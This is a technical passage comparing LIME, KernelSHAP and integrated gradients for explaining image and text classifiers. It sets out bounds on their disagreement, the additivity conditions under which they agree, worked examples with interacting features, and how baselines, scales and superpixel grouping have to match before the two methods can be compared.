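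Assume that $f$ is continuous and made of smooth pieces, as networks of rectified units are, and that any two gradients inside the box differ by at most $G$ in Euclidean length. The averaged gradient $g$ is a mean of gradients inside the box, so no gradient there is further than $G$ from $g$. But the gradient of the residual at a point $y$ is $\nabla f(y)-g$. The residual therefore changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance. It is zero at the baseline, and no point of the box is further from the baseline than the input is, so

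$$|r(y)|\le G\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

everywhere in the box. At large bandwidth the gap is the difference between two averages of $r$, each no larger than this in absolute value. Hence

$$|\beta^f_j-\mathrm{IG}(J_j)|\;\le\;2G\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The gap is at most twice the largest difference between gradients, multiplied by the distance from baseline to input. If the gradient is constant, $G=0$ and the two methods agree exactly.

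In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) study the closely related problem of how far the scores can move when one model replaces another. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, neither do their outputs on inputs with some features removed, so scores that combine those outputs linearly can change by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. For the Banzhaf value, which LIME computes at large bandwidth, the multiple is $2\sqrt d$ when the change in all $d$ scores is measured by Euclidean length. This corresponds to a factor of 2 for each score, which matches the factor above when the two models are the network and its averaged plane. They give no single multiple for LIME in general, because it depends on the weights and other choices.

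The bound is very loose. In the example, the only gradients are $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,0)$, which differ by 1, and the distance from baseline to input is $\sqrt2$. So the bound is 2.83, about a hundred times the actual gap of 0.029.

Part of the slack is easy to remove. For every copy with patch $j$ present, there is one that is identical except that patch $j$ is absent. The gap is the average difference in $r$ between the members of such pairs. Going from one to the other moves only the pixels of patch $j$, over a distance $D_j=\big(\sum_{u\in J_j}(x_u-x'_u)^2\big)^{1/2}$. This gives

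$$|\beta^f_j-\mathrm{IG}(J_j)|\le G\,D_j ,$$

which is 1 in the example. It is still 35 times the gap, since the bound assumes that the residual always changes in the same direction and as fast as possible, whereas in the example the changes are 0.229 upwards and 0.171 downwards and nearly cancel.

For a 299 by 299 colour photograph with a black baseline and a typical pixel value of one half, the distance from baseline to input is about 259. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the first bound needs gradients that differ by less than 0.0002 throughout the box. With 60 patches of equal size, the patch version relaxes this to 0.003. Even that would be hard to verify, because $G$ is a maximum over a region with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The bound does show that a more nearly constant gradient gives a smaller guaranteed gap. Cancellation can also produce good agreement when the gradient varies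 a lot, as the example shows.

### Finite sums

In practice, the averaged gradient is approximated by a Riemann sum. The same derivation shows that LIME applied to the plane with this approximate slope returns the approximate integrated gradients scores, summed over patches. However, the plane no longer matches the network's output exactly at the input.

With 20 steps ending at the input, the points are $\alpha=0.05,0.10,\dots,1$. Fourteen of them lie on the rising part of the example, so the scores are $\tfrac{14}{20}(0.8,0.6)=(0.56,0.42)$. They add up to 0.98, so the plane falls 0.02 short of the network's output at the input. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this shortfall always equals the numerical integration error in the total. Errors in separate features can have opposite signs and cancel in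 the total, so individual scores can be inaccurate even when the shortfall is small.

Garreau and Mardaoui's sum runs from the input towards the baseline, including the baseline but not the input. On the example, it would include 15 rising points out of 20 and give $(0.60,0.45)$. The first score then equals LIME's by coincidence. Shifting the sum by one point changes that score by 0.04, more than the true gap of 0.029 between the two methods. When a network has a sharp bend along the line, 20 steps are too few to measure a disagreement of this size.

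### Unequal weights along the line

Integrated gradients give every point on the line the same weight, and several newer methods do not. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) inserts a non-negative weight $q(\alpha)$ into the integral:

$$(x_u-x'_u)\int_0^1 q(\alpha)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha .$$

These scores also correspond to a plane whose slope is the weighted average of the gradients, and applying LIME to that plane returns the weighted scores. However, the plane may not resemble the network. The weighted scores add up to $\int_0^1 q(\alpha)F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, where $F(\alpha)$ is the network's output along the line. This equals $f(x)-f(x')$ for every network only if $q=1$. With any other weight, a plane that matches the network's output at the baseline generally doesn't match it at the input.

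Path-sampled integrated gradients are a special case. To make scores depend less on a single baseline, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws new baselines at random from the line between $x'$ and $x$, computes ordinary integrated gradients from each one to the input, and averages the results. The gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only when the new baseline lies before $\alpha$, so its weight $q(\alpha)$ is the probability of that event, which is the cumulative distribution function of the draws. If the draws are uniform, $q(\alpha)=\alpha$, so points near the input count most and points near the original baseline hardly at all. This formula makes random draws unnecessary. A single weighted Riemann sum takes as much computation as the ordinary one, and for smooth models its error falls like $1/m$ in the number of steps $m$, compared with $1/\sqrt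 m$ for random draws.

The average of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is ½, so uniform sampling halves the scores of a linear function. For the four-pixel function with LIME coefficients 0.38 and 0.12, path-sampled integrated gradients give 0.19 and 0.06, so they disagree with LIME even where ordinary integrated gradients match it exactly. On the saturating network, the path-sampled scores are $(0.204,0.153)$. Kamalov and colleagues prove that path-sampled scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, which here is $1-0.643=0.357$.

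Rescaling the weight to $q(\alpha)=2\alpha$ fixes the linear case, but on the saturating network it gives $(0.408,0.306)$, which sums to 0.714 instead of 1. The ranking of the two features stays the same, because the gradient in the example either points in one fixed direction or vanishes. In trained image networks, the gradient's direction changes along the line. Miglani and colleagues compared the scores from the stretch where the logit climbs with those from the flat stretch. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps that differ only in scale, was 0.26 for Inception-v3 and 0.47 for VGG-19. If the climb ends 28% of the way along the line, it gets 28% of the total weight under equal weighting but only 8% under $q(\alpha)=\alpha$. Uniform path sampling therefore shifts the explanation further towards the flat stretch, which can also change the order of the patches.

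Kamalov and colleagues claim that uniform sampling reduces noise. They model the gradient along the line as a smooth signal plus independent random noise and show that uniform sampling cuts the variance of a score to a third. Simulations with three small functions confirm the ratio. But the variance falls because the scores shrink. For a linear function, the score falls to a half and its square to a quarter, so the variance relative to the squared score rises by a third. With the rescaled weight $2\alpha$, the variance is 4/3 of the ordinary variance. Under the same noise model, equal weights give the lowest variance of all weights that average to 1.

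Other methods give more weight to gradients at points where the output changes. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is rising at that point, so the flat stretch contributes nothing. On the saturating network this gives $(0.8,0.6)$, the coefficients of the rising part. They state that the method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients under the same assumptions, but these scores add up to 1.4 while the output changes by 1, so completeness fails here as well.

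Reweighting the features at each point, without changing the points, can preserve completeness. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that split each small change of the output along the line among the features, with shares that add up to 1, so the scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. One existing member, Important Direction Gradient Integration, makes the shares proportional to the squared gradients. Its scores can differ from LIME's even for a linear function. For $0.8x_1+0.6x_2$ at $(1,1)$, it gives 0.896 and 0.504, while LIME and ordinary integrated gradients both give 0.8 and 0.6.

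## Which nonlinear functions keep the agreement, and which break it?

LIME and integrated gradients agree on the averaged plane because it is linear. They also agree exactly on a nonlinear function if the superpixels do not interact, meaning that the effect of one superpixel never depends on the contents of the others. The function can be arbitrarily curved within each superpixel.

### Functions that are additive across superpixels

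Suppose the model is a constant plus one function per superpixel,

$$f(y)=c+\sum_{j=1}^d f_j(y_{J_j}),$$

where $y_{J_j}$ stands for the pixel values in patch $j$. In an altered copy, LIME either keeps the whole patch or replaces the whole patch, so $f_j$ takes only two values, $f_j(x_{J_j})$ and $f_j(x'_{J_j})$. The output on a copy is therefore

$$f(x(z))=f(x')+\sum_{j=1}^d z_j\big[f_j(x_{J_j})-f_j(x'_{J_j})\big].$$

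This is linear in the mask even though $f$ is not linear in the pixels. As with linear functions, the regression fits every output exactly, so the bandwidth has no effect. LIME's coefficient for patch $j$ is the expression in square brackets.

Integrated gradients give the same number when summed over patch $j$. The gradient for a pixel in the patch involves only $f_j$, so the patch's scores are the integrated gradients of $f_j$ alone. By completeness, they add up to $f_j(x_{J_j})-f_j(x'_{J_j})$. The proof requires each $f_j$ to be continuous and to have an integrable derivative along the line from baseline to input. ReLU networks meet both conditions.

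For example, let $f(x)=x_1^2x_2+x_3/(1+x_4)$, with pixels 1 and 2 in the first patch and pixels 3 and 4 in the second. With baseline 0 and all inputs equal to 1, both methods attribute 1 to the first patch and ½ to the second. Pixels 1 and 2 interact, but this affects only how integrated gradients divide the first patch's total between them.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove a similar result for sums of single-variable functions. For these functions, attribution methods all give the same scores if they satisfy completeness, give zero to variables that the function ignores, and explain a sum of functions by adding their explanations.

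Additivity is also necessary if the methods are to agree for every input, baseline and bandwidth. To see this, take an input and a baseline that differ only in patches 1 and 2. As the bandwidth goes to zero, LIME's coefficients become the drops in output when each patch is removed alone. Integrated gradients always add up to the full change, so agreement requires the two drops to add up to it too:

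$$\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(x'_1,x_2)\big]+\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(x_1,x'_2)\big]=f(x_1,x_2)-f(x'_1,x'_2).$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the contents of the two patches. Rearranging gives $f(x_1,x_2)-f(x'_1,x_2)=f(x_1,x'_2)-f(x'_1,x'_2)$, so changing patch 1 has the same effect whatever patch 2 contains. The same argument works for any two patches, whatever the others contain, so $f$ must be additive across patches. A function with interactions can still happen to give equal scores for a single picture and bandwidth.

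### The diagonal and the corners

To see what interactions do, let $h(z)$ be the output on a picture in which patch $j$ has moved a fraction $z_j$ of the way from baseline to input. The possible values of $z$ fill a cube with one dimension per patch. Integrated gradients use the slopes of $h$ on the cube's main diagonal, where all patches have moved equally far:

$$\mathrm{IG}(J_j)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt .$$

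LIME and KernelSHAP use the values of $h$ only at the corners, where every $z_j$ is 0 or 1. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes Shapley values as an average over paths along the edges of the cube, where each step switches one feature fully on.

LIME depends only on the network's outputs at the corners, while integrated gradients depends only on its outputs near the diagonal. The methods can agree only if the function's values in these two regions are related.

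The multilinear extension, a standard construction from game theory, makes the link explicit. Let $\tilde h(z)$ be the expected output when each patch $j$ independently keeps its pixels with probability $z_j$ and otherwise takes the baseline's. This function matches $h$ at every corner of the cube and is linear in each $z_j$ separately. Its slope in direction $j$ at $(t,\dots,t)$ is the average change in output from adding patch $j$ when every other patch is present with probability $t$.

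*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem of Guillermo Owen that connects this slope to the Shapley value: averaging it over the diagonal gives exactly the Shapley value. At $t=\tfrac12$, the other patches are present or absent by a fair coin flip, so the slope there is LIME's coefficient at large bandwidth. At $t=1$, all other patches are present, which is LIME's limit as the bandwidth goes to zero. In formulas,

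$$\text{KernelSHAP}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde h}{\partial z_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt,\qquad \text{large-bandwidth LIME}_j=\frac{\partial\tilde h}{\partial z_j}\big(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12\big).$$

Integrated gradients can therefore differ from large-bandwidth LIME because the network's output inside the cube differs from the multilinear extension, or because the slope at the midpoint of the diagonal differs from the average slope along it.

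The second difference disappears if patches interact only in pairs, because the slope of $\tilde h$ is then linear in $t$, so its average equals its midpoint value. An additive function plus products of pixels from two different patches, such as $x_1x_2$, therefore keeps the agreement at large bandwidth but loses it at smaller bandwidths.

### Three functions that interact

In the next three examples, the baseline is 0, all inputs are 1, and each input is its own superpixel.

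The first function is a product of $p$ inputs, $x_1x_2\cdots x_p$. On the diagonal, its slope in each direction is $t^{p-1}$, which averages to $1/p$, so integrated gradients gives each input $1/p$, as do Shapley values. Large-bandwidth LIME takes the slope at the midpoint, $1/2^{p-1}$. The two values are equal for $p=2$, but for $p=5$ they are 0.2 and 0.0625. With 60 superpixels and the default bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for five interacting patches is about 0.07.

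The surrogate also fits this function badly. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives the surrogate's intercept at large bandwidth as the mean output over all masks minus half the sum of the coefficients. For five inputs, the intercept is $1/32-0.3125/2=-0.125$, so the surrogate's value at the original input is $-0.125+0.3125\approx0.19$, while the function's value is 1.

LIME still ranks the five inputs equally, so a rank correlation would not detect the error here, though it can when the model contains other terms. If we add $0.1x_6$, integrated gradients rank the sixth input last, with 0.1 against 0.2 for each of the others, while large-bandwidth LIME ranks it first, with 0.1 against 0.0625.

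The second function, $x_1^2x_2$, keeps the interaction between two inputs but squares one of them. Its slopes on the diagonal are $2t^2$ and $t^2$, so integrated gradients give $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. At the corners, $x_1^2$ equals $x_1$, so LIME gives the same result as for $x_1x_2$, which is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ at large bandwidth. The Shapley values are also $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) finds the same split, with the variables swapped, for the interaction in $x_1+x_1x_2^2$.

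*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) gives the general rule that integrated gradients divide each interaction term in the Taylor expansion at the baseline among its variables in proportion to their exponents. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that the same rule applies to integrated gradients averaged over many baselines.

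Integrated gradients and LIME can disagree on images even if the network squares no pixel. Suppose a network multiplies three pixels, two of which lie in the same superpixel. Those two pixels change together, so the function of the superpixels is $z_1^2z_2$. Integrated gradients give the first superpixel $\tfrac23$ and the second $\tfrac13$, while LIME gives them equal coefficients.

The gap depends strongly on the distance to the baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, work out both sets of scores for $x_1x_2^2$ with any baseline. Swapping the variables and subtracting gives a gap for each input of $x_1^2x_2$ with absolute value

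$$\tfrac16\,(x_1-x'_1)^2\,\lvert x_2-x'_2\rvert .$$

With only two inputs, this is also the gap between integrated gradients and large-bandwidth LIME. Moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ reduces the gap from 0.167 to 0.021, although the total change in output falls only from 1 to 0.875.

The third function shows that the methods can even disagree about a sign:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+c\,x_1(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

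On the diagonal, $x_1=x_2$, so the last term and both its derivatives are zero. Integrated gradients give $(1,1)$ for every $c$. But at the corner $(1,0)$ the last term equals $c$, and the output there is $1+c$. The other outputs are 0 at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(0,1)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$. Large-bandwidth LIME then gives

$$\beta_1=\tfrac12\big[(1+c)+1\big]=1+\tfrac c2,\qquad \beta_2=\tfrac12\big[1+(1-c)\big]=1-\tfrac c2 .$$

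If $c > 2$, the second coefficient is negative, but the integrated gradient is still 1. The averaged plane here is $x_1+x_2$, so the last term is the entire residual.

| Function | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | LIME, large bandwidth | LIME, bandwidth near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ | 0.2 each | 0.2 each | 0.0625 each | 1 each |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
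| $x_1+x_2+4x_1(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 1, −3 |

Garreau and Mardaoui expect LIME and integrated gradients to be similar for sufficiently smooth models. The bound on the gap depends on how much the gradient varies over the box. All four functions in the table are polynomials, so they are smooth in the usual sense of having derivatives of every order, but the gradient of the last one varies more as $c$ grows.

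### When integrated gradients equal KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP agrees with integrated gradients on more functions than LIME does because, like integrated gradients, it averages over the diagonal. When absent features take the values of one fixed baseline, its coefficients are what Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley values. If $h$ is multilinear, then $\tilde h=h$ and the formulas for the two methods are identical. They also agree if $h$ is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one, since each method's explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations of the terms.

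Sun and Sundararajan prove that no other functions give agreement for every input and baseline. More functions give agreement when the input and baseline are fixed. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) shows that on the unit cube the methods also agree for products that apply the same one-variable function to each input, such as $e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$, and for sums of such products. The inputs in each product are interchangeable, so both methods divide the change in that product equally among them.

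Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values agree on a symmetric function when the inputs move equally far from the baseline, but they can differ when the inputs move unequally. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline 0, both methods attribute 4 to each input at $(1,1)$. At $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi report integrated gradients of 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and baseline Shapley values of 170 and 46.

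They also compare the methods on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(5,1)$. Integrated gradients credit everything to the smaller input, giving $(0,1)$, because raising the larger one never changes the minimum along the line. The paper prints baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but its own definition gives ½ and ½, because with a zero baseline the minimum is 0 at every corner except $(5,1)$, where it is 1. Leaving an absent feature out of the minimum, instead of setting it to zero, gives the printed numbers.

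The maximum function, which image networks often use to pool neighbouring values, behaves similarly. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the same input, the attributions are $(5,0)$ under integrated gradients and $(4.5,0.5)$ under baseline Shapley values.

A trained network usually only approximates the true function, so it can have interactions that the true function lacks. Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting networks of rectified units to 10,000 noisy samples from known functions. One function, which included a cube and an exponential, was additive in its five variables, so the two methods agree on it exactly. The methods did not agree exactly on the fitted network, but Feng and colleagues judged the differences at 100 random inputs to be insubstantial.

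Another function had eight variables and several kinds of interaction, including a maximum. The differences were not much larger for the fitted network than for the true function. These are small problems with known answers, so they provide little evidence about image classifiers with millions of weights.

Dividing the features more finely also brings Shapley values closer to integrated gradients. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) sets out the classical result that, for suitable functions, Shapley values on ever finer divisions converge to the integral along the diagonal. For a concrete case, let the output be the squared mean brightness of region A times the mean brightness of region B, and let a white picture fade in from black. If each region consists of $m$ equal superpixels, the Shapley values in region A add up to

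$$\frac23-\frac1{6m}.$$

This is ½ for one superpixel per region and 0.661 for thirty. Integrated gradients give ⅔ for any $m$. Large-bandwidth LIME does not converge to the same totals. Its coefficients add up to ½ in region A and $\tfrac14+\tfrac1{4m}$ in region B, so with many superpixels their ratio approaches the correct 2 to 1, but their sum approaches ¾ instead of 1. The result depends on the output being a smooth function of averages, so it does not cover a network that reacts to the sharp edges between kept and blacked-out patches.

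### Steps and trees

Discontinuous functions break the agreement even if they are additive. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the case considered here, the picture contains the shape and the replacement image is black. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, LIME assigns 1 to that superpixel and 0 to all others, at any bandwidth. If the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ at large bandwidth, as with the product of $p$ inputs. Tests on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies and default settings came close to these values.

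Integrated gradients give every pixel a score of zero because the detector's output is constant except where it jumps. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a Riemann sum of the gradients doesn't include the jump. Sarpong and Commey list differentiability along the line as an assumption behind completeness. Kinks from rectified units don't break completeness, because the output stays continuous there, but a jump does. The completeness check detects this failure because the scores add up to 0 while the output changes by 1.

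Making the detector continuous restores completeness, but integrated gradients and LIME still disagree. For example, suppose the detector multiplies the pixel values themselves, and the shape has ten white pixels, nine in one patch and one in another. Integrated gradients give the first patch 0.9 and the second 0.1. LIME gives both ½ at large bandwidth, because removing either patch sets the product to zero.

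Another way is to replace each threshold with a steep ramp from 0 to 1. As the picture fades in from black, the darkest pixel of the shape crosses its ramp last, and until then the product is zero. If the ramps are narrow enough not to overlap, integrated gradients assign the entire change to the patch containing that pixel, while LIME still treats all $p$ patches equally. A Riemann sum would be unreliable here. If the last ramp covers a thousandth of the line, 20 evenly spaced points miss it about 98% of the time, and all the scores are zero. When one point does hit it, the patch's estimated score is about 50 instead of 1.

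Random forests and other tree ensembles have the same problem as the original detector. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and outputs a constant in each, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients are therefore zero for every feature, while LIME's coefficients are generally not, because its altered copies of the input fall in different regions. Feng and colleagues recommend baseline Shapley values as more widely applicable for this reason. They note that an existing extension of integrated gradients to functions with jumps uses baseline Shapley values at the jumps.

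### One attention layer

The models above are much simpler than a real network. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for LIME and ordinary gradients on a small text classifier with one attention layer, the main component of a transformer. The layer computes a vector $v_t$ for each word $t$ and averages these vectors with attention weights $a_t$. A final linear layer with coefficients $w$ turns the average into a score. A softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one word means less to the others, and the words interact.

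LIME for text removes words by replacing them with a placeholder for an unknown word. Let $a'_t$ and $v'_t$ be the attention weight and vector of the placeholder at position $t$. For one attention head and a long document without repeated words, LIME's coefficient is approximately proportional to

$$a_t\,w^\top v_t-a'_t\,w^\top v'_t .$$

Gradient times input gives

$$a_t\,w^\top v_t+a_t\,s_t\,w^\top(v_t-\bar v),$$

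where $s_t$ is the word's attention score before the softmax and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of all the vectors. The formulas share only the first term. LIME subtracts what the placeholder would contribute, while the gradient adds the effect of a small change in the attention weights. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the explanations differ considerably apart from that shared term.

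The paper does not analyse integrated gradients, but the additivity condition covers the case it studies. Its LIME formula assumes that the document fills only a small part of the model's input window, with placeholders in the remaining positions. Replacing words then hardly changes the denominator of the softmax, so the output is nearly a sum of separate functions, one per word. With the placeholders as the baseline, the integrated gradients for each word therefore total approximately $a_t\,w^\top v_t-a'_t\,w^\top v'_t$. LIME's coefficient has the same value when the output is exactly additive. This argument no longer applies when the document fills the window, because each replaced word can change the attention on all the others.

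## Which settings must match before the two can be compared?

LIME and integrated gradients can disagree because superpixels interact inside the network, and this disagreement gives information about the network. Using different baselines, outputs or numbers of samples can also make them disagree, even when the function is linear.

### Both methods as linear fits

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) describe eight attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, as ways of fitting a linear function to a network. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning which altered inputs the fit uses and how often, and in their loss, which measures how far the linear function is from the network on those inputs.

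Let $h(z)$ be the output when each feature $u$ has moved a fraction $z_u$ of the way from baseline to input, and let the linear function be $g(z)=b+\sum_u w_uz_u$. LIME's neighbourhood consists of masks, and its loss is the weighted squared error in the output:

$$\mathbb E_{z\in\{0,1\}^d}\Big[\pi(z)\big(h(z)-g(z)\big)^2\Big].$$

For integrated gradients, the neighbourhood consists of inputs in which all features have moved by the same fraction $\xi$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss compares slopes instead of outputs, so Han and colleagues call it gradient matching:

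$$L(w)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[\sum_u\Big(\frac{\partial h}{\partial z_u}(\xi,\dots,\xi)-w_u\Big)^2\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_u$ to zero shows that the best $w_u$ is the average slope. By the chain rule, $\partial h/\partial z_u$ is the feature's difference from the baseline times $\partial f/\partial x_u$, so

$$w_u=(x_u-x'_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\xi(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\xi=\mathrm{IG}_u .$$

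Han and colleagues prove this for a zero baseline, where moving by a fraction $\xi$ means multiplying the input by $\xi$, but the calculation is the same for any other baseline. The offset $b$ drops out of the loss because a constant has no slope. Setting $b$ to the output at the baseline, as they suggest, makes $g$ the averaged plane.

All features must share the same random fraction $\xi$. If each had its own independent fraction, the altered inputs would fill the box between baseline and input instead of the line. For the product of five inputs, the fit would give each input $1/16=0.0625$ instead of 0.2. LIME at large bandwidth also gives $1/16$, and its coefficients match those of the independent-fraction fit for every multilinear function.

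Han and colleagues object that LIME's fit is not true function approximation, because the network takes continuous pixel values while the surrogate takes zeros and ones. Their example is a sum of sine waves, $\sum_u\sin(w_ux_u)$, at an input where every $w_ux_u$ is a multiple of $\pi$. The output is then zero under every mask, so LIME's coefficients are zero no matter how steep the waves are.

This is a valid reason not to use LIME's coefficients to predict the output for half-faded images, but it doesn't favour integrated gradients in this example. The function is additive, so by completeness each feature's integrated gradient is $\sin(w_ux_u)-\sin 0=0$ as well.

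### Gradient scale and contribution scale

The inputs of the linear function also determine the units of its coefficients. If the inputs are pixel values, a coefficient gives the change in output per unit change in a pixel's value, which is the gradient scale. If the inputs are mask entries or fractions, a coefficient gives the change in output from moving the feature from its baseline value to its input value, which is the contribution scale.

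For $f=x_1+3x_2$ at the input $(4,1)$ with baseline zero, the gradient is $(1,3)$, so $x_2$ ranks first. Integrated gradients and LIME both give $(4,3)$, so $x_1$ ranks first. All three explanations describe the function exactly, yet the rank correlation between the gradient and the other two is −1.

Multiplying a gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline converts it to the contribution scale. The reverse conversion divides by that difference, so it fails when the difference is zero. It also fails for a superpixel, which has no single difference from the baseline.

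C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, has coefficients on the gradient scale, so the units cannot be inferred from the name LIME alone. It adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of removing features, then fits an ordinary linear regression with equal weights and no penalty. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) define C-LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* and prove that its coefficients converge to the output of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

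With a single feature, the proof is short. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the noisy input $a$ and the output, divided by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the noise. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for Gaussian noise, this covariance equals $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative. Hence

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a))}{\sigma^2}=\mathbb E[f'(a)],$$

with C-LIME on the left and SmoothGrad on the right. Agarwal and colleagues tested the result with small networks on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. On all three, the two explanations agreed after about 100 noisy copies. They left any link to integrated gradients for future work.

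C-LIME cannot replace LIME in a comparison with integrated gradients, even after conversion to the contribution scale, because it samples only around the input. For example, the network $\min(1,\,0.8x_1+0.6x_2)$ is saturated at $(1,1)$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, only about 3 in 100,000 samples fall where the output changes. C-LIME therefore gives both features values near zero, which remain near zero after multiplication by the difference from the baseline. Integrated gradients give the features 0.571 and 0.429.

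Han and colleagues found the same division between scales on World Health Organization data. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health features. They used seven of the eight methods to explain its predictions for 100 random test points and measured the distances between the explanations.

The explanations formed two clusters that match the two scales. One contained SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the other contained LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

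This is weak evidence that LIME and integrated gradients agree on nonlinear networks. A linear regression predicted life expectancy almost as well as the network, with a mean squared error on the test data of 0.000098 against the network's 0.000082. The network may therefore have been close to linear, in which case all the methods in the second cluster would agree.

The scale also affected which methods did best when Han and colleagues tested the explanations. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. The contribution-scale methods did best when they set those features to zero, but the gradient-scale methods did best when they added noise instead. This fits the same paper's theorem that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood.

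### Baseline

Baselines are easy to mismatch by accident because the defaults differ. LIME fills a removed patch with the patch's own average colour, while integrated gradients usually start from a black image. An R version of LIME, documented by tidymodels, uses a grey background instead.

The earlier four-pixel function, $f(x)=0.1+0.5x_1+0.2x_2-0.4x_3+0.3x_4$, illustrates this effect. The input is $(0.8,0.6,0.5,1.0)$, with pixels 1 and 2 in the first patch and pixels 3 and 4 in the second.

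| Baseline for both methods | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Uniform dark grey, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Average colour of each patch | 0.03 | 0.175 |

The function is linear, so LIME and integrated gradients give the same scores in every row. But with default settings, LIME gives the scores in the last row and integrated gradients gives those in the first, so the two methods rank the patches in opposite orders.

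In real images, a baseline mismatch often shows up in uniform patches. If a superpixel is a single shade of grey, replacing it with its average colour changes nothing, so LIME's coefficient for it is zero at large bandwidth, apart from sampling noise. With a black baseline, the patch's integrated gradients can be large because every pixel in it differs from black.

The simplest way to match the baseline to LIME's replacement image is to replace every patch of the picture exactly as LIME would, then use the result as the baseline for integrated gradients. If integrated gradients are averaged over several baselines, LIME's coefficients should be averaged over the same replacement images.

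A matched baseline can still be a poor one. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting, divided into 84 patches, that a network recognises with 99.5% probability. Replacing patches with an average colour left most altered copies scoring near the top of the range, so the regression had little variation to explain. Replacing them with black produced scores across the whole range.

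A baseline close to the input has a similar effect. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions, using the average state as the baseline. Inputs near the centre of the system's range are close to this baseline, so all three variables get low scores there.

Changing the baseline can matter as much as changing the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) rates integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images by how quickly the output rises when the top-scoring pixels are added and falls when they are removed. The rating was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image.

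Tan and colleagues ran LIME with five solid replacement colours and with the patch average. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the average Jaccard index for the single top superpixel stayed below 0.7. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, because their LIME runs also varied a lot when only the random seed changed.

### Grouping of pixels

Both methods must use the same superpixels, and the integrated gradients must be summed over all the pixels and all three colour channels in each superpixel. Averaging per pixel instead can change the ranking. If a superpixel of 900 pixels has a total of 0.3 and one of 100 pixels has a total of 0.1, the larger ranks first by total, but the smaller has three times the average. Sarpong and Commey describe an existing method, XRAI, that divides by area. Its region scores are therefore not directly comparable with LIME's coefficients.

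Pixel scores must also keep their signs when they are summed over a patch. Many heatmaps show absolute values, which is fine for display only. In the four-pixel example with the grey baseline, the pixel scores in the second patch are −0.12 and 0.24. Their sum is 0.12, the same as LIME's coefficient, while the sum of their absolute values is 0.36. Taking absolute values before summing makes the scores of patches with mixed signs too large, and the patch totals no longer add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

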